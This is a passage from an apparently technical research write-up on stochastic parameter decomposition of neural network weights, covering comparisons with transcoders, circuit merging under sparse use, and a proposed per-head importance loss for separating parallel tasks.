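With matched objectives, the decomposition no longer has the best trade-off between loss and sparsity, but it is more stable. Transcoders trained together seem to learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, so they fail when the pattern changes.

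The methods also differ in how many parts they use as the number available changes. With anything from half to four times the original number of components, the decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. The number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, and many of the new units were narrower versions of old ones. This difference matters for any claim about how many parts a network has. Since transcoders replace the weights with new ones, even a good transcoder wouldn't show how the original matrices divide.

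### How separate circuits can merge

Sparse use can leave two circuits in one component even when they never operate at the same time. Suppose a matrix sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0), task A supplies only a, and task B supplies only b. The matrix can be split into a component that reads a and a component that reads b, and each input then needs one component. But the whole matrix has rank 1, because both tasks write to the same direction, so it can also be left as a single component that every input needs. The importance loss is the same either way, so it does not favor separating the tasks.

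*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a larger theoretical example with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. Only one circuit is active at a time, and each group of eight shares either the neurons it reads from or the neurons it writes to. The eight matrices in a group therefore sum to a single rank-one matrix. Replacing the 64 correct components with eight merged ones does not increase the importance loss.

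The penalty on frequent use is meant to break this tie. Each time an input needs a component, the penalty grows by about log₂ n, where n is how many times inputs in the batch need that component. If all 64 circuits are equally common, merging groups of eight makes n eight times as large and adds log₂ 8 = 3 to the penalty per input. At the relative weight used for the language model, this raises the loss one and a half times as much as needing an extra component does, so the correct division should now have the lower loss.

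This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and the researchers aren't sure that their penalty is the best choice. In some decompositions they saw signs of merging. A component seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along its read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Selected tasks can therefore end up in the same component even when their inputs are fully separate.

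### Why sparse use can't separate parallel tasks

The method depends on some parts of the network being idle, but with parallel tasks such as Xu's three operations, no task is ever idle. The following argument is based on the losses, not on experimental findings.

Suppose two heads read the output of the earlier two-by-two matrix W along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Projecting W onto these directions gives one component per task. Splitting W by rows also gives two components, but each serves both tasks. The components have the same rank in either split, and almost every input needs both of them. None of the losses distinguishes the division by task from the division by rows, or from countless others.

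The closest experimental evidence comes from matrices that are needed on every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* inserted an identity matrix into the toy model of superposition. The method split this matrix into as many components as its rank, as the researchers had expected for a matrix needed in full on nearly every input. It also decomposed the matrix that reads the neurons in the compressed computation model into a single block of 50 components, with no preferred directions inside it.

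The same model also shows that parallel tasks aren't always a problem. It has to produce all 100 outputs every time, so its functions are formally parallel. But most inputs are zero, and a function whose input is zero has nothing to compute. The method could therefore split the first matrix by function. Xu's operations, by contrast, always require computation, even when the answer is zero.

In Xu's networks, the losses could even favour dividing the weights into components shared across operations. The table that gives each number its starting vector can be divided by number into 97 rank-one components, of which each input position needs only one. Dividing it by operation requires at least three components at every position, since each operation needs information about every number. The method would therefore tend to divide the table by number, with each component contributing to all three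 answers.

Grouping the components afterwards doesn't help. The researchers merge components that the same inputs tend to need. For two components needed equally often, they merge them if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the chance that an input needing one also needs the other, k is the number of groups, and α sets how strongly the procedure avoids large groups. As c approaches 1, the right side grows without limit. Components that are needed on every input would therefore always end up in the same group, whichever operations they serve.

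### Splitting the loss by head

One could look for parallel tasks by giving each component a separate importance for each head. The method would remove components according to their importance for addition and compare only the addition head's output with the original, then do the same for the other heads. The importance loss would sum the importance values over all heads.

In the two-by-two example, dividing W by task then gives a total of 2 components needed, summed over heads, because each head needs one. Dividing it by rows gives 4, because each head needs both, so the two divisions no longer tie. In effect, each combination of an input and a head becomes a separate example, which turns parallel tasks into selected ones. This uses task labels, but it doesn't force every task to have its own part. If three heads all rely on the same rank-one component, keeping it whole gives a total of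 3, while splitting it into three smaller copies gives 9, because every head would need all three. A shared step would therefore remain a shared component, whereas projecting the weights onto a task's subspace always produces a separate part.

However, the merging problem would return. If one row of the table of starting vectors is divided into three parts, one for each operation, each head needs one part. If the row stays whole, each head still needs only one component, so the importance loss is 3 in both cases. The penalty on frequent use would have to include uses by all the heads, so that one component serving three heads receives a larger penalty than three components serving one head each do in total.

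Such a method would also need a control for divisions that any set of heads would produce. One could mix the three heads' scores at random into three artificial heads, measure squared error instead of differences in probability, and repeat the decomposition. If the artificial heads needed as few components as the real ones, the result would be weak evidence about the operations. A sensible first test would use a small hand-built network that computes two tasks in parallel, where each task has some weights of its own and shares others, so that one could compare the recovered components with the known ones.
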